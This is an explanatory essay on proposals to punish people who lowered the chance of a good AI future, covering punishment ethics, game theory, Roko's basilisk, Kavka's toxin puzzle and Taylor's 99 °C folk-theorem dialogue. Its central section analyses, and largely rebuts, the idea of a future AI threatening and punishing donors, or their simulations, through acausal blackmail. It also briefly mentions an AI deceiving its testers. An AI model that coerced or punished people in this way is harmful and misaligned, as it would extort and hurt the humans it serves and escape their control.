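# Punishing those who lowered the chance of a good AI future: the proposal, its ethics and its strategic costs

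## The proposal and the ideas needed to judge it

Some people who write about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed that, if there is a good AI outcome, society should punish those whose earlier actions made it less likely and reward those who helped. A good AI outcome, which older writing calls a "positive singularity", is a future in which very capable AI exists and serves human and other morally important interests. Judging the proposal requires some philosophy of punishment and some game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

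*Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems* (2023), a short dialogue that Jessica Taylor posted on the forum LessWrong as jessicata, opens with the plainest form of the proposal. A character called Rowan says that, once someone has managed to build aligned AGI, we should "punish those who committed cosmic crimes" that "sufficiently" lowered the chance of a positive singularity. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can do, and it is aligned if its goals fit human interests. The view is Rowan's and not Taylor's, and the other character, Neal, argues against it for the rest of the dialogue. In an argument from 2010, the AI itself would punish people who had given too little money.

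Rowan does not define a cosmic crime. "Cosmic" presumably refers to the stakes. Suppose that a failed attempt at advanced AI would kill all of the roughly 8 billion people alive. An act that lowers the chance of success from 80% to 79% then kills 80 million people in expectation. But Rowan's condition for punishment is that the attempt succeeded. The offender would therefore be punished for making a catastrophe more likely for a while, though it never happened.

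### What the proposal leaves open

Rowan's "we" could be a state, a court or an AI system. The choice matters because most definitions of punishment require whoever imposes it to have the authority to do so. In *How can punishment be justified?*, Duindam imagines a man who learns that his neighbour has robbed a shop and locks him in the basement. The robber may be no worse off there than in prison, but his captor has still done something outrageous. An AI that carried out a court's sentence would resemble a prison officer, while one that acted on its own judgement would be more like the captor. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014) describes a dispute between those who think that only the state, speaking for the whole community, may punish crimes and those who think that anyone has some right to punish a wrongdoer.

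Those punished could be the leaders of AI companies, their employees, or bystanders who understood the danger and did nothing. They could also include AI systems, such as one that had deceived the people testing it. The same encyclopedia entry gives two tests for whether someone can deserve punishment: whether they can be responsible for wrongdoing, and whether they can understand the punishment as condemnation and not merely as rough treatment. Small children may fail both. Philosophers disagree about whether corporations and states pass, and the same tests would apply to an AI system.

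People can lower the chance of a good AI future in different ways. An executive might release a system over her safety team's objections, which is an act, or a legislator might let a safety bill lapse, which is an omission. A researcher who publishes a dangerous method may only have created a risk that other people then chose to run. Agreement that punishment is justified is widest when someone intentionally or knowingly violates another person's important rights, as in murder, and almost as wide for attempts. There is less agreement as the link to a violation gets weaker and the offender's state of mind less culpable, and some philosophers reject punishment for negligence altogether. Rowan's "sufficiently" implies a cut-off on this scale, measured in probability, but Rowan doesn't say where it falls.

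Finally, the punishers might or might not announce the policy beforehand. A legislature could pass a law now. People with no present power to punish anyone could declare what they would like to see done later, as Rowan does. Or nobody could say anything until afterward. Retroactive punishment here means harm deliberately imposed for an act that no rule in force at the time made punishable. A declaration on a forum is not a rule in force, so punishing someone who had read Rowan's line and ignored it would still be retroactive, even though she had some warning. The declaration could still be a threat, meaning a declared or predictable policy of harming someone if they act in a certain way, where imposing the harm also leaves the threatener worse off in some way.

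Punishment can either inflict a harm or withhold a benefit. Suppose that a good AI outcome makes a country so rich that its government pays every citizen $10,000 a year. Excluding an offender from the payments withholds a benefit, because she still has what she had before. Taking $10,000 a year from her savings inflicts a harm. But the distinction depends on the baseline. If everyone has come to see the payment as a right, losing it will feel much like a fine, and if the benefit is a cure for a fatal disease that she has, withholding it kills her. *Retributive Justice* sets a minimum for punishment that covers both: a hardship, or at the very least the withdrawal of a benefit that the person would otherwise have enjoyed.

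### Deterrence and desert

Punishment needs a justification because it deliberately does what people normally ought not to do to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001) recounts how the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart broke the problem into separate questions: why have a system of punishment at all, whom may it punish, and how severely? The answers can rest on different grounds. Hart justified the institution by its benefits, then limited it by principles of fairness that forbid punishing the innocent or punishing the guilty too harshly.

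Deterrence is the benefit people usually have in mind. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham gave the classic statement in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). In chapter 13, *Cases Unmeet for Punishment*, he called all punishment an evil in itself, which a legislator should allow only so far as it promises to prevent some greater evil. He thought its main purpose was to control action. Punishment could do this by reforming the offender or disabling him from offending again, but above all by making an example of him to others. The harms he counted include the restraint on people who obey the law, the fear of those who have broken it and await the consequences, the suffering of those punished, and the distress of people close to them.

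Bentham also listed cases in which a penalty cannot prevent the act. In the clearest case, the legislator makes the law only after the act. In a similar case, the law exists but nobody has brought it to the person's notice. A penalty also cannot prevent the act if the person doesn't know that it tends to cause the harm, like an engineer who sees no danger in the system she is improving. The same is true if she knows of the danger but mistakenly believes in some circumstance that would excuse the act, like an engineer who hurries her company along because she wrongly thinks a less careful rival will otherwise get there first. Punishing any of these people could still discourage someone else from a similar act later. Anyone who defends retroactive punishment as a deterrent therefore has to name later acts that it would prevent, or show that people foresaw the punishment in time to be deterred.

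Foreseeing a penalty is not enough to deter someone either, because deterrence also depends on how likely she thinks the penalty is. Suppose an executive stands to gain $10 million from a reckless release and would be fined $50 million if convicted after a good AI outcome. If she sees a 50% chance of a good outcome and a 30% chance of conviction after one, her expected fine is $7.5 million, so she still expects to profit from the release. If the chance of conviction rises to 40%, her expected fine equals her $10 million gain and she is indifferent.

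The other usual justification is desert. Philosophers who rely on it, called retributivists, hold that people who do serious wrong deserve to suffer in proportion to it, and that it is good in itself for a legitimate punisher to see that they do. Immanuel Kant, in the passage that Duindam reprints, insisted that a court may punish a man only because he has committed a crime and never merely as a means to some other good. He imagined an island people who agree to dissolve their society and scatter across the world, and argued that they must first execute the last murderer in their prison, even though no society would remain for the execution to protect. So-called negative retributivists do not go so far. They treat wrongdoing only as a condition that a person must meet before anyone may punish her, and look for the positive reason to punish elsewhere, usually in deterrence.

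Desert applies readily to past acts because it concerns only what people have already done. It requires a wrongful act or omission, an agent responsible for it, and a proportionate penalty. Setting a proportionate penalty for Rowan's cosmic crimes would require some view of what a person deserves for lowering humanity's chance of a good future by one percentage point.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg held that desert is a moral notion, prior to public institutions and their rules. On that view, an act could deserve punishment before any legislature had thought of banning it. The philosopher David Dolinko distinguished deserving something from anyone's having the right to provide it. For example, a loving son may deserve half of an estate that his father perversely left to a worthless brother, but this doesn't entitle anyone to take the brother's share. Retributivists reply that a wrongdoer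 forfeits her right not to suffer punishment, so at least someone may impose it.

International law is stricter about timing. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, forbids convicting people for acts or omissions that were not crimes under national or international law when they committed them, or giving them a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time (text in the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Prohibition on retrospective criminal laws*, 2013). It makes an exception for acts that were already criminal under the general principles of law that the community of nations recognises. *A Commentary on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* traces this exception to a worry that the treaty might otherwise cast doubt on the war crimes prosecutions after the Second World War.

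### The prisoner's dilemma and repeated play

Much of the argument about the proposal uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table gives one version in dollars, with your payoff first.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 10, 10 | 0, 15 |
| **You defect** | 15, 0 | 1, 1 |

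You earn more by defecting whatever the other player does. If she cooperates, you get $15 instead of $10, and if she defects, you get $1 instead of nothing. She can reason the same way, so you both defect and get $1 each, when you could have had $10 each by cooperating.

Mutual defection here is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody gains by changing only their own. A player who switched alone to cooperation would drop from $1 to $0. Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switched alone to defection would go from $10 to $15. *Explaining “Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems”*, a follow-up to Taylor's dialogue, points out that the definition covers only changes by one player at a time. Mutual defection is therefore an equilibrium even though the players would each gain $9 if they switched together.

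The minmax payoff is the most a player can secure when all the others act to make that player's result as bad as possible. In this game, the worst the other player can do to you is defect. Your best reply is to defect too, so your minmax payoff is $1. No Nash equilibrium can leave you with less, because you could get at least $1 by defecting.

Repeating the game can make cooperation possible, but only if the players do not know when it will end. Suppose they know there will be ten rounds. In the tenth, neither has later rounds to consider, so both defect. Cooperating in the ninth cannot change that, so both defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Without a known last round, this reasoning has no starting point, and threats about later rounds can sustain cooperation. For instance, each player might cooperate until the other defects and then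 defect forever.

How well this works depends on how much the players care about later rounds. The discount factor, δ, is the present value of a dollar received in the next round, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. At δ = 0.9, that dollar is worth 90 cents now. δ can also represent the chance that there will be a next round. Permanent cooperation is worth 10/(1 − δ). Defecting against a partner who will retaliate forever brings 15 once and then 1 in every later round, which is worth 15 + δ/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.9, cooperation is worth 100 and defection 24, so cooperation is much better. At δ = 0.2, cooperation is worth 12.50 and defection 15.25, so defection is better. The two are equal at δ = 5/14, or about 0.36.

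Tit-for-tat is a milder strategy in which a player cooperates in the first round, then copies whatever the other player did in the previous round. Someone who defects once against it and then goes back to cooperating earns $15 and then $0, where steady cooperation would have earned $10 in each round, so the lapse does not pay if δ is above one half. After a single accidental defection, players who retaliate forever get $1 a round for the rest of the game, while two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting and average $7.50 a round. In both strategies, players retaliate by withholding cooperation, which earns them more in that round than cooperating would, whatever the other player does.

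A punishment that inflicts harm is usually different, because the punisher also loses something. Suppose that, after a single round of the game, your partner can spend $2 to destroy $6 of your money. If you are sure she will do this whenever you defect, defecting on a cooperator leaves you with $9 instead of $15, so you do better to cooperate for $10. But once you have defected, punishing you can't change what you did, and with no more rounds to come, she is better off keeping her $2. If you see this in advance, you have no reason to fear her. The follow-through problem is that once an act is past, carrying out a threat or promise leaves you worse off and can no longer change the act. Retributivists have a motive to pay the $2 anyway, since they think you deserve the loss. The philosopher Warren Quinn offered another solution, arguing that if it was rational to make the threat, that makes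 it rational to carry it out. Promises of reward have the same problem, because paying a helper who has already done the work can't change how much she did.

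## The 2010 argument that a benevolent AI would punish people who gave too little

On 23 July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a benevolent AI might one day punish people who had understood existential risk but given less than all their spare income to reduce it. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or a similarly final catastrophe. People now call the argument Roko's basilisk, after a mythical reptile that kills with a glance, because reading the argument was supposed to put the reader in danger. It is an extreme case of the follow-through problem, because nobody had declared the threat, the AI that would carry it out did not exist, and by the time it did, the donations would be long past.

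### The argument step by step

Roko had in mind a design proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong. This AI would pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. If someone built such an AI and it became more powerful than any government, it would wish that it had existed sooner. More than 150,000 people die every day, as RationalWiki, a site critical of LessWrong, notes in its article *Roko's basilisk*, and the AI could have saved many of them. It would also wish that humanity had run less risk of destroying itself first. For both reasons, it would have wanted people to give more money to the cause.

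Roko argued that the AI might have committed itself to punishing all potential donors who knew about existential risks and gave less than 100% of their disposable incomes. People who expected to be punished for holding back would presumably have given more, so an AI disposed to punish would have received more help than one disposed to forgive. They could expect the punishment without a message from the AI if they understood its design well enough to predict what it would do.

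The policy would spare anyone who had never heard of the problem because, as Bentham argued, a penalty cannot deter someone who doesn't know of it. A banker who had never thought about AI would enjoy the good AI outcome, while a donor who had given away 90% of her spare income would be punished. Roko guessed that the victims might be "the least generous half" of the people then working to reduce existential risk. People who had thought about this argument would be in the most danger, since they were best placed to predict what the AI would do. If a donor had already died, the AI might punish a simulation of her instead, but that prospect would have frightened her only if she regarded the simulation as herself.

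According to RationalWiki's article, Roko's post also described a way to avoid punishment. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, everything that can happen does happen in some branch of the universe, so someone who buys a lottery ticket wins in some branch. If she has firmly resolved to donate the winnings, she has done enough to avoid punishment. When a commenter asked whether Roko was doing this, Roko answered "sure". An AI that accepted this would gain very little from its threat, because lotteries pay out less than they take in.

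### How the point of the argument was lost

Roko wrote that the punishment "would be unjust" but was "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian". Utilitarians judge acts by the total well-being that results, and Roko worried that an AI built to do good might reason this way. Rob Bensinger's *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015) quotes an exchange from the comments in which someone objected that threats of torture would lead a mob to storm the institute working on such an AI rather than bring in donations. Roko replied, "Right, and I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks", and called for a different design that could not use negative incentives on people who were reducing existential risk.

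Roko concluded that nobody should build the AI, but most retellings have him telling people to help build it or suffer. Bensinger traces the mistake to a confusion between a conditional and a conclusion. Roko claimed that if we build this AI, it will punish us. Someone who accepts that could decide either to donate or to oppose building it. Bensinger complained that the sites which described the argument as a way of raising money never gave an example of anyone using it for that.

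The forum's response made the confusion worse. Yudkowsky deleted the post within hours, called Roko an idiot and banned the subject. He later explained that he had thought the argument obviously wrong, but that some variant might work and that spreading such ideas could not benefit anyone. Roko had reported that the idea was giving someone at Yudkowsky's research institute terrible nightmares. The ban, which lasted until October 2015, made outsiders curious and prevented the people who could have corrected them from discussing the subject on LessWrong. RationalWiki became the main source, and even Beth Singler's scholarly article *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* cites RationalWiki's copy of the deleted post.

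### Why an AI might punish when it is too late

Most decision theorists who prefer a particular theory prefer causal decision theory, under which an agent should choose the option with the best effects. Roko's AI could not affect the past, so if it followed this theory, it would see only downsides to punishing people. Donors who could foresee this would have no reason to be afraid.

But causal decision theory is known to give an odd result when you play the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section against an exact copy of yourself. Your copy will choose whatever you choose, so you will get $10 each if you cooperate and $1 each if you defect. Under causal decision theory, you should still defect, because your choice does not cause your copy's. Yudkowsky proposed a rival, timeless decision theory, under which you would cooperate because the two choices are correlated. The cryptographer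 Wei Dai then developed updateless decision theory. In its most popular version, the agent chooses the best general policy rather than the best act in the situation at hand.

LessWrong's page on the affair explains how Roko used these theories with a story about Alice and Bob. Bob is a program that will run after Alice has made her choice, and she has a full copy of his code. He could do things she likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she hasn't. If Bob is a causal agent, Alice can see in the code that he won't waste resources on punishing her for a decision already made, so she keeps her money. However, Bob might treat his decision as the output of a procedure that Alice has already worked through in her head. In that case, if he would punish her, she has already predicted it, and she leaves him the money.

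Alice's prediction and Bob's decision match because both come from the same code, much as two calculators give the same answer to the same sum, so nothing has to travel backward in time. Writers on these theories call such influence acausal. It depends on how well Alice can predict Bob. If she has only a rough idea of him, she may not be able to tell whether he would punish her, and then his willingness to punish gains him nothing.

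### Kavka on threats that it would be wrong to carry out

The philosopher Gregory Kavka had studied a related difficulty in nuclear strategy. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, because spies or leaks would probably expose a bluff. If the attack came, retaliating would punish the leaders responsible and stop them from dominating the world. But it would also kill many millions of innocent people and might spread enough fallout to destroy the human race, so the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. Kavka argues that forming the intention could still be right, because it could prevent the attack, and then the nation would never have to retaliate.

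He then argued that a good and rational agent could not form this intention. Someone who recognises conclusive reasons against an act, and whose intentions follow her reasons, can't sincerely intend to do it. She would first have to corrupt herself, perhaps through re-education that left her more attached to revenge than to innocent lives. Alternatively, she could hand the decision to someone known to be vengeful, or to a machine that retaliates automatically.

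*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) presents a simpler version of the problem. A billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you very ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check whether you do. The money will arrive hours before you are due to drink, and you keep it even if you don't. But you know now that by the afternoon you will have a good reason not to drink and no reason to drink, so it is hard to see how you can intend to at midnight. The contract rules out tricks such as hiring someone to kill you if you don't drink. Kavka concluded that our reasons for acting constrain our intentions, much as evidence constrains our beliefs.

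Roko's AI is in a similar position. The donations arrive first, like the million dollars. Punishing corresponds to drinking the toxin, and the donors' prediction corresponds to the brain scan. If Kavka is right, a benevolent AI that would see no reason to punish anyone afterward cannot have had a sincere policy of punishing people, and a donor who understood the AI would know that.

David Gauthier disagreed with Kavka. He argued that if you could sincerely form the intention to drink the toxin, it would be rational to drink it the next day, since people who can do this end up richer. An AI that reasoned this way might punish. Alfred Mele criticised this reply and a related one by Edward McClennen in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (1996). Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, built a mathematical model to find the best course of action, but judged the resulting action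 irrational, which left the model useless to a rational player. Kavka and Gauthier's disagreement is much the same as the one between causal and policy-based decision theories.

Roko's AI is in one respect less able to deter people than Kavka's nation. The nation forms its intention before the attack, when it can still deter the attacker, whereas the AI comes into existence after the donors have decided. Its designers, however, live at the same time as the donors. They could announce that they were going to build an AI that punishes people who give too little. This would be an ordinary threat that needs no unusual decision theory, and an example of Kavka's retaliating machine. But the designers would then have their own problem following through, because once they had the money and the AI was nearly finished, they could easily delete the punishments and spare everyone the suffering.

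Philosophers have also questioned whether the wrongness of a threat depends on the intention behind it. In *Deterrence and Deontology*, McMahan opposes nuclear deterrence but rejects the popular argument that it is wrong just because it involves a conditional intention to do wrong. David Lewis, replying to Kavka in *Devil's Bargains*, points out that a deterrent intention may be wrong for independent reasons, such as being too risky or unlikely to succeed. The threat in Roko's argument looks very unlikely to succeed.

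### What the threat would be worth

A small model shows how much the threat would have to achieve. Suppose that a share q of the people threatened comply, that each of them contributes b, and that punishing each of the others costs c. For each person threatened, the policy is worth

qb − (1 − q)c.

Punishing people who gave too little breaks even when q, the share of people who comply, equals c/(b + c). Here b is the extra amount a compliant donor gives and c is the cost of punishing one person. If b is $50,000 and c is $10,000, the policy makes a net gain when more than one person in six complies. If 30 out of 100 comply, the AI's side gains $1.5 million and spends $700,000 on punishing the other 70, for a net gain of $800,000. If only 10 comply, it loses $400,000.

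Once the 30 have paid, the AI has the $1.5 million whatever it does next, and it can save $700,000 by not punishing the other 70. A causal agent treats q as settled, so it doesn't punish them. An agent that chooses policies treats q as dependent on its own policy, because donors have predicted that policy, so it may punish all 70.

The formula flatters the threat, though, because it gives the AI's willingness to punish the credit for all 30 donors. Some of them might have paid out of fear even if the AI was never going to punish anyone. Let q₀ be the share who would comply in that case. What the AI gains by really being willing to punish is

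(q − q₀)b − (1 − q)c.

If 28 of the 30 would have paid anyway, carrying out the punishment brings in only two extra donors. They give $100,000 between them, but the punishment costs $700,000, so the AI would have done better to leave people afraid and punish no one.

For a benevolent AI, c must also include the suffering of the people it punishes, since it cares about them. But b could be enormous. About 150,000 people die each day, so an AI that could prevent all these deaths would save about 100 lives for every minute sooner it arrived. If one donor's money made it arrive a minute sooner, a simple utilitarian calculation might justify a good deal of suffering. This sort of calculation is probably what worried Roko.

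The model also leaves out people who would respond to the threat by fighting the project. A person can escape the punishment by complying, but also by making sure that nobody builds the AI. Suppose that 5 of the 70 who refuse campaign against the project and that each sets it back by $200,000. The net gain of $800,000 becomes a loss of $200,000. Others may avoid learning about existential risk, since the threat applies only to people who know about it, and the cause would then lose potential donors.

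### Yudkowsky's replies

In 2014, Yudkowsky replied to the argument at length on Reddit (LessWrong's page on the argument reproduces his reply). He began with the objection that the AI would gain nothing by carrying out the punishment once it existed, but conceded that this objection is not decisive by itself. His own decision theory was one of several that reject the usual reasoning about the prisoner's dilemma, and anyone who rejects that reasoning may also have to reject the objection.

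His other main objection was that the two sides know too little about each other. The AI would most like people to believe in the punishment without its having to punish anyone. A real threat would influence donors more than a bluff only if they could tell the two apart, and Yudkowsky said that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to do so. In the model, this means that q and q₀ are practically the same. With the figures above, they would have to differ by more than 14 percentage points for real punishment to be worthwhile for the AI. Perfect prediction isn't necessary, but donors in 2010 had no AI to examine and only a sketch of a design for one. They also had no reason to expect this AI rather than one with the opposite wishes. This objection is the best of them because it holds whichever decision theory is correct.

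It might weaken with time. People who could inspect an AI's workings in detail, or who had watched it behave in thousands of tests, could predict it better than Roko's readers could. They would also be better able to correct it. Yudkowsky said that if he had ever expected some design to torture people who didn't help, he would "just build a different AI instead".

A third reply is to adopt a refusal policy, a settled policy of not giving in to threats. In his angry comment of 2010, Yudkowsky wrote that there was an "obvious equilibrium" in which you engage in all positive acausal trades and ignore all attempts at blackmail. If everyone follows this policy, q is zero and the threat is worth −c for each person threatened, so an agent that foresees this has no reason to make the threat. People who follow the policy can still keep bargains that benefit both sides, including a promise of reward.

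### Whether refusal works for people who waver

LessWrong's page recommends a credible commitment never to give in, but few people can make one. A frightened person may resolve to refuse and then pay. In the model, however, refusal does not need to be perfect. The threatener loses money whenever q is below c/(b + c), which in the example would still be true if 16 of 100 people gave in.

Roko's demand is also unusually easy to refuse. A mugger demands your wallet once, while you are frightened and he is standing in front of you, but Roko's AI would demand all your spare income, year after year, and could not remind you. Weakness of will therefore makes people more likely to refuse. In a 2016 survey of people connected with LessWrong, which RationalWiki's article reports, 142 of 1,606 respondents (8.8%) said that the argument had made them anxious, and another 189 (11.8%) said that it had but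 that they worried about everything. The respondents chose themselves, so the figures may not be representative. But the number who gave away all their spare income because of Roko must be close to zero.

Refusing to pay may not protect someone who is one member of a group. If Anna would never pay but most of her colleagues would, the outcome depends on whether the AI can tell them apart. If it can, it gains nothing by threatening her and may leave her alone. If it has one policy for everybody, her colleagues' payments may make the threat worthwhile, and she is punished along with anyone else who didn't pay. RationalWiki's article answers the version in which the AI punishes simulations. Any simulation accurate enough to count as Anna would also show that she refuses, so one that didn't show this would not be her. This answer does not help her if she is still alive when the AI arrives.

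Refusing also works only if the threatener responds to it. An agent that had committed itself to punishing regardless would punish Anna anyway, at a loss. Yudkowsky uses the ultimatum game to explain how he would respond to agents of this kind. In this game, one player demands a share of a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. If the sum is $10, and the other player demands $6 when Yudkowsky considers $5 fair, he says he would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then expects slightly less than the $5 she would have got by asking for a fair split. Yudkowsky also loses money, since he expects about $3.33 instead of $5, but he accepts this because the policy gives people no reason to make unfair demands.

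No one has proved that ideal agents would adopt a policy of refusing blackmail. According to LessWrong's page, no one has formally shown that the newer decision theories give in to blackmail, or worked out how to define an equilibrium without it.

### Telling a threat from a fair penalty

Someone who refused to be moved by any penalty would ignore speed limits and drive into other people. A sensible refusal policy therefore needs to distinguish blackmail from penalties that people should take into account. The payoffs can't be used to distinguish them, because a speeding fine and a demand for protection money both make you worse off unless you do what somebody else wants, and both may cost more to enforce than they bring in.

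Yudkowsky's example relies on a prior idea of what is fair, since the $6 demand is objectionable only because $5 was the fair share. A prior idea of wrongdoing can similarly help us judge punishment. In *Justification of Deterrent Violence*, Farrell argues that some deterrent violence is justified on the same grounds as self-defence. His principle is that if a person knowingly forces someone else, through his own wrongful conduct, to choose between harming him and being harmed, it is fairer for him to suffer the harm. A penalty is then fair when it responds to such conduct. If the person threatened has done nothing wrong by refusing a demand, backing that demand with harm is blackmail.

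Roko's donors don't fit the principle well. Keeping $5,000 for a holiday does not force anyone to choose between harming you and being harmed, and the danger is over once there is a good AI outcome. An executive who knowingly releases a system that may kill people fits better, at least while he is still doing it. The case for punishing the donors depends on whether they did wrong by not giving more, because if they did not, the AI is extorting money from them.

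### Punishing people for what they did not give

It can be wrong to do nothing. In 1972, the philosopher Peter Singer imagined walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. Almost everyone agrees that you ought to wade in, even if it ruins your clothes. Singer argued that the same reasoning requires well-off people to give far more to famine relief than they do. If he is right, his reasoning may also require them to give a great deal to prevent human extinction.

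Even so, others are not automatically entitled to punish people who fail in a duty to give. French and German law make it a crime not to help someone in an emergency, but only if the bystander could have helped without serious danger to herself. English law generally punishes a failure to act only if the person had a special duty, such as a parent's duty to a child or a lifeguard's to a swimmer. By that standard, a safety officer at an AI company who noticed a dangerous fault and kept quiet would be much easier to blame than a schoolteacher who had read about existential risk and donated nothing. The officer had taken on the job of reporting faults, and her report might have stopped the release.

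An ordinary donor's contribution has a small and indirect effect. RationalWiki's article cites the novelist Charles Stross, who noted that people today would play only a very indirect part in creating an AI that developed by improving itself. He compared blaming any of them for its late arrival to punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for not foreseeing what her descendants would do. The comparison is a little unfair to Roko, who had in mind only people who knew what was at stake. But someone can know that a cause matters without knowing whether their own $1,000 would change anything, and in 2010 no one could say which research would help.

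The size of the demand is also hard to defend. States punish tax evasion, but taxes have public rates, apply to people whether or not they have thought about what the money is for, and leave them something to live on as they choose. Roko's levy takes everything beyond necessities and applies only to those conscientious enough to have studied the problem. It would punish someone who gave $900,000 of a spare $1 million, but not someone who had only $100 to spare and gave it all. If any shortfall brings the same punishment, a person who knows she will never manage 100% has no reason to give 50%. And if the AI did punish the least generous half, however much everyone gave, donors could escape only by giving more than others, and half would always fail.

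## The 2023 dialogue and its temperature game

Roko's AI would have threatened a small group of donors. In Jessica Taylor's dialogue *Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems*, Neal has a more general worry about Rowan's plan to punish cosmic crimes. He argues that if people are willing to hurt each other even when it also hurts themselves, they can sustain almost any arrangement, including one that makes them all miserable. His example is a simulation of a hundred prisoners who keep the temperature at 99 °C, although each has a dial that would lower it.

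### Rowan's case and Neal's answer

Neal begins by saying that to punish someone is to "pessimize" her utility function, which means deliberately making things worse by her own standards. He warns that agents who do this to each other, even in restricted cases, could end up in a bad equilibrium. Rowan replies that in repeated games it is correct to defect against people who defect against you, as tit-for-tat does. Neal points out that tit-for-tat only withholds a favour, and the player who retaliates loses nothing by doing so.

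Rowan then suggests that a punishment that costs the punisher something and the offender more might encourage cooperation more effectively. Neal answers that cooperation doesn't need it. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation already gives both players more than their minmax payoffs ($10 against $1 in the version used earlier), and by the folk theorem this makes it a possible equilibrium of the repeated game. Rowan infers that the option to punish lowers everyone's minmax payoff, so it makes more bad equilibria possible without adding any good ones. Neal agrees and concludes that punishment is useless.

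### What the folk theorem states

Game theorists knew the folk theorem in the 1950s, but nobody wrote it up properly until the 1970s, which is how it got its name, according to *Explaining “Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems”*. It has several versions, and the basic one is Theorem A in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, by the economists Fudenberg and Maskin (1986).

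A list of payoffs, one for each player, is feasible if some mixture of a game's outcomes would produce it. If a feasible list gives every player more than her minmax payoff, and the players discount the future little enough, then the game repeated forever has a Nash equilibrium in which each player's average payoff is the one on the list. Neal uses a slightly looser version, which assumes infinitely patient players and requires only that everyone gets at least her minmax payoff and that someone gets more.

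The proof is short. The players follow a plan that produces the listed payoffs, and if one of them departs from it, the others hold her to her minmax payoff forever. Let v be her payoff under the plan, m her minmax payoff and B the most she could get in one round by departing. She gains at most B − v once, then loses v − m in every later round. With a discount factor of δ, departing does not pay if

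δ ≥ (B − v)/(B − m).

For mutual cooperation in the dollar game, this is (15 − 10)/(15 − 1), or 5/14, the same figure as before. If several players deviate at once, the others ignore it. This works in the proof because a Nash equilibrium only requires that no player can gain by deviating alone.

Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, had already proved a narrower result for supergames, which are games repeated forever. Sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that they all prefer to some Nash equilibrium of the single game by threatening to play that equilibrium forever if anyone deviates. The threat is credible because in a Nash equilibrium each player is already doing the best she can given what the others do. Game theorists call an equilibrium subgame perfect if every threat in it would be worth carrying out when the time came.

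The permanent minmax punishment in Theorem A often fails this test, because the punishers can lose a lot by carrying it out. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that patient players can still sustain the same wide range of outcomes with credible threats if there are only two players or if, roughly, each player's payoff can be changed independently of the others'. With three or more players, players are willing to punish because they are rewarded afterward.

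Friedman's theorem and the later one differ in much the same way as Neal's two kinds of retaliation. Friedman's players threaten nothing worse than the equilibrium they would have reached without threats, so nobody can end up below it. The later theorem allows threats down to the minmax payoff, which can support outcomes that are worse for everyone than having no threats.

### One hundred dials

In Neal's simulation, each prisoner can set a dial anywhere from 30 to 100, and the temperature in Celsius is the average of all the settings. The prisoners' bodies repair themselves, so they never die of the heat. Each round lasts ten seconds, and a prisoner's payoff is the negative of the temperature. Turning one dial down by one degree lowers the temperature by a hundredth of a degree, whatever the other prisoners do. So in a single round everyone would choose 30, which is the only Nash equilibrium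 and also the best outcome for all.

But the prisoners are following a rule. Each round has a target, which starts at 99, and everyone sets the dial to it. If anyone goes below the target, the target for the next round is 100. Otherwise it is 99.

| What the prisoners do | Temperature |
|---|---|
| All choose 99 | 99.00 |
| One chooses 30, the rest 99 | 98.31 |
| All choose 100 | 100.00 |
| One chooses 30, the rest 100 | 99.30 |
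| Two choose 30, the rest 100 | 98.60 |
| All choose 30 | 30.00 |

Suppose Maria turns her dial down to 30. The temperature drops to 98.31, so she gains 0.69 of a degree. In the next round everyone chooses 100, and she loses a full degree compared with 99. She comes out ahead only if she discounts the next ten seconds by more than 31%. Turning the dial down only a little doesn't help either, because she gains less and the punishment is the same. So she and everyone else leave their dials at 99.

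The worst the other prisoners can do to Maria is choose 100. Her best reply is 30, which makes the temperature 99.3, so her minmax payoff is −99.3. By the folk theorem, sufficiently patient prisoners could sustain any temperature from 30 up to just below 99.3. Friedman's theorem doesn't support any temperature above 30, because no outcome is better for the prisoners than the equilibrium of the single game. Temperatures above 30 therefore depend entirely on the prisoners' willingness to use a punishment that hurts everyone, including whoever imposes it.

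### Whether the prisoners would carry out the punishment

Many readers on LessWrong did not believe this. They could understand punishing someone who made the place hotter, but not enduring more heat yourself to punish someone who had made it cooler. Whether the threat is credible depends on how long the punishment lasts.

Tom is supposed to choose 100 in the round after Maria's lapse. If he chooses 30 instead, the temperature is 99.3 and he gains 0.70 of a degree. But because he went below the target, the next round, ten seconds later, is also set at 100, one degree hotter than it would have been. Choosing 100 is therefore worth it for him if his discount factor is at least 0.70. A discount factor of 0.69 was enough to deter Maria from a single lapse, so at 0.70 or above the arrangement is subgame perfect, meaning that nobody gains by departing from the rule, whatever has happened before.

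Because a round lasts only ten seconds, even people far more impatient than anyone you are likely to meet would obey the rule. At a discount factor of 0.70 per round, for example, a degree of relief a minute from now is worth about 0.12 of a degree now.

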